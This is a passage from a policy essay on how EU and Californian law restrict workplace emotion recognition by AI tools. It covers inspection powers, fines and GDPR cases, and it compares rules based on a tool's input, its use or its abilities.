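Authorities have stronger powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the high-risk requirements and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention weights or representations, although these would be far more useful than source code. The code that runs an encoder can be identical before and after sentiment training, because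 what the model learns is stored in its weights.

One way a vendor can deny that its tool is high-risk is to argue, under Article 6(3), that the tool poses no significant risk even though it belongs in one of the Act's high-risk categories. The vendor must then record its reasons before selling the tool and register it in an EU database, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, shortened the registration form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority that doubts the classification must re-evaluate it, and a vendor that misclassified its tool to avoid the requirements faces a fine.

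Alternatively, the vendor can say that its tool does not recognise emotions at all, as a seller of sentiment analysis naturally would. The vendor then isn't relying on Article 6(3), so Article 80, read literally, doesn't apply, and the vendor has nothing to register. The authority would have to use its general powers to find out what the tool does, and it might not know the tool exists until somebody complained. Anyone, including a call-centre agent, can complain under the rule in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

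The general powers are probably the only ones that matter until the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027, because there is little to enforce with the special powers over high-risk systems before then. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system on the market by that date is exempt from the high-risk requirements unless its design later changes significantly. The bank's voice tool could therefore stay exempt from them for years, but the ban on emotion inference at work has no such exception.

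The European Union's 2026 changes also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for many systems whose developer made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, and can appoint outside experts. If the company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. These are the Act's clearest powers for the testing that probes require. But they don't cover small vendors that fine-tune another company's encoder, who remain the responsibility of national authorities.

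### Fines and penalties

*Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) gives the maximum fine for breaking the EU's ban on emotion inference as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for most companies, and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. INNOQ's *Article 99* gives limits of €15 million or 3 percent for breaking other obligations, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false information.

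The penalty for false information could matter a lot for claims about what a model contains. A vendor would arguably be giving misleading information if it told an authority that its encoder held no emotion information, and its only evidence was a probe run on the data used to fit its eraser. The vendor would be safer stating exactly which probes failed to detect emotion, and on what data.

California's AB 1883 has much lower penalties: an employer may have to pay up to $500 per violation, according to the text in CalMatters. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, order temporary measures and issue citations, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Both can ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal costs. An earlier version would have let employees sue, but the enacted law drops that provision. It still lists employees among those who may recover the penalty,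 so their position is unclear.

The cost to an employer depends on what counts as one violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) points out that the total could grow quickly if each employee, use or incident counts separately. Suppose a call centre uses a forbidden tool on 200 agents, each of whom takes 10,000 calls a year. The maximum penalty is $1 billion if each call is a violation, but only $100,000 if each agent counts once, which a large employer might treat as a cost of doing business.

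The Californian law doesn't mention access to models, and inspectors may rarely need it. They have to show that an employer used a tool to infer emotional states, and the best evidence is likely to be in the employer's dashboards, settings and emails. Evidence about the encoder would help mainly if the employer claimed that the tool could not do what a manager had used it for.

### Cases under data protection law

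In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ruled on a system very much like the bank's voice tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The authority found that this broke several of the GDPR's main principles, fined Budapest Bank and ordered it to leave emotions out of its voice analysis. It also held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately, because they were in a subordinate position.

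The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify it as biometric. Data protection law can therefore restrict emotion analysis even where a company disputes that its data is biometric, and the same reasoning might apply to analysing transcripts. The authority's reported reasoning depends on what the bank did with its recordings, not on what its model represented internally.

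A 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in case C-184/20, gives some support to people who worry about unused information. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online. The court held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. One could argue by analogy that if anyone could work out a caller's emotion from a representation, the representation already contains that emotion in the legal sense.

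The analogy is weak, though. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes health and sexual orientation but not emotions, so the argument would work best where a voice revealed something like depression. Readers of a public website can also draw the conclusion themselves, but they would have to train a probe to read anger from 768 numbers.

Authorities have had little time to make decisions under the AI Act's own ban in Article 5(1)(f), as the inspection rules in Article 74 have applied only since August 2026. Decisions should become easier to track, because national authorities must now report to the European Commission every year on prohibited practices and the measures they took, and the AI Office must publish its findings of non-compliance.

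### Three ways to write the rule

Legislators could restrict emotion recognition based on a tool's input, its output and use, or its abilities. The table compares a simple version of each rule. The input rule restricts inferring feelings from biometric data, the use rule restricts inferring emotional states from any data, and the ability rule restricts any model from which a probe can read emotions.

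| Tool | Input rule | Use rule | Ability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names emotions from transcripts | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
| Gives three sentiment labels from the voice | Probably restricted | Unclear | Restricted |
| Writes subtitles from speech | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |

The best argument for an input rule is that it is easy to check. An inspector can usually tell whether a tool receives audio or text without examining the model, and a company can work out whether the rule covers a tool before buying it. The rule also protects people where they have least control over what they reveal.

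But an input rule does not cover text, and researchers have found some of the clearest differences between anger, sadness and fear in text models. A call centre could transcribe its agents' calls, send the transcripts to a general language model and ask which agents sounded resentful. Member states could close this gap for employees, because the AI Act lets them adopt rules that are more favourable to workers (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

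A rule about outputs and use addresses the harm more directly, since the harm is the same whether a manager judges an agent by her voice or by her emails. Such a rule doesn't depend on whether the vendor calls a score "sentiment", because an inspector can also ask what managers did with it. The Budapest Bank decision suggests that authorities can enforce such rules without new technical methods.

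The strongest objection to a use rule is that employers can easily hide how they use the system. A manager can look at a timeline of negative scores, conclude that an agent is demoralised and never write it down. An employer can switch on an emotion feature after an inspection. A use rule therefore works best if employers must record which features they enabled and who looked at the results, and if employees can complain without much risk.

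An ability rule would deal with hidden use because a compliant model would have no emotion recognition to switch on. It would also apply before anyone was harmed, and a vendor couldn't avoid it by renaming its outputs. But almost any good speech or language encoder would probably break it, and nobody could certify that a model complied.

A narrower ability rule is more plausible, and the EU now has a model for one. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban can cover a system built for other purposes if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. This applies only if users can get that result without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. (That legislators spelled this out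 for images and not for emotions is one more reason to doubt that the emotion ban covers an unused ability.)

A similar rule for emotion would cover a voice tool with an emotion display that customers could switch back on. It probably wouldn't cover an encoder that needed new labels and a new output layer, although a critic could object that such a layer may contain only a few thousand numbers and take minutes to train. Inspectors could check compliance by trying to get emotion labels out of the product as sold, which is much easier than proving that its encoder holds no emotional information.

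A use rule that covers text as well as voice seems the best of the three for employees, with the narrower ability rule added for vendors. It is less clear whether an input condition should remain for customers. Without one, a shop that used a language model to find angry complaints in its inbox would face the same requirements as one that analysed its customers' faces, and many people would think that excessive.
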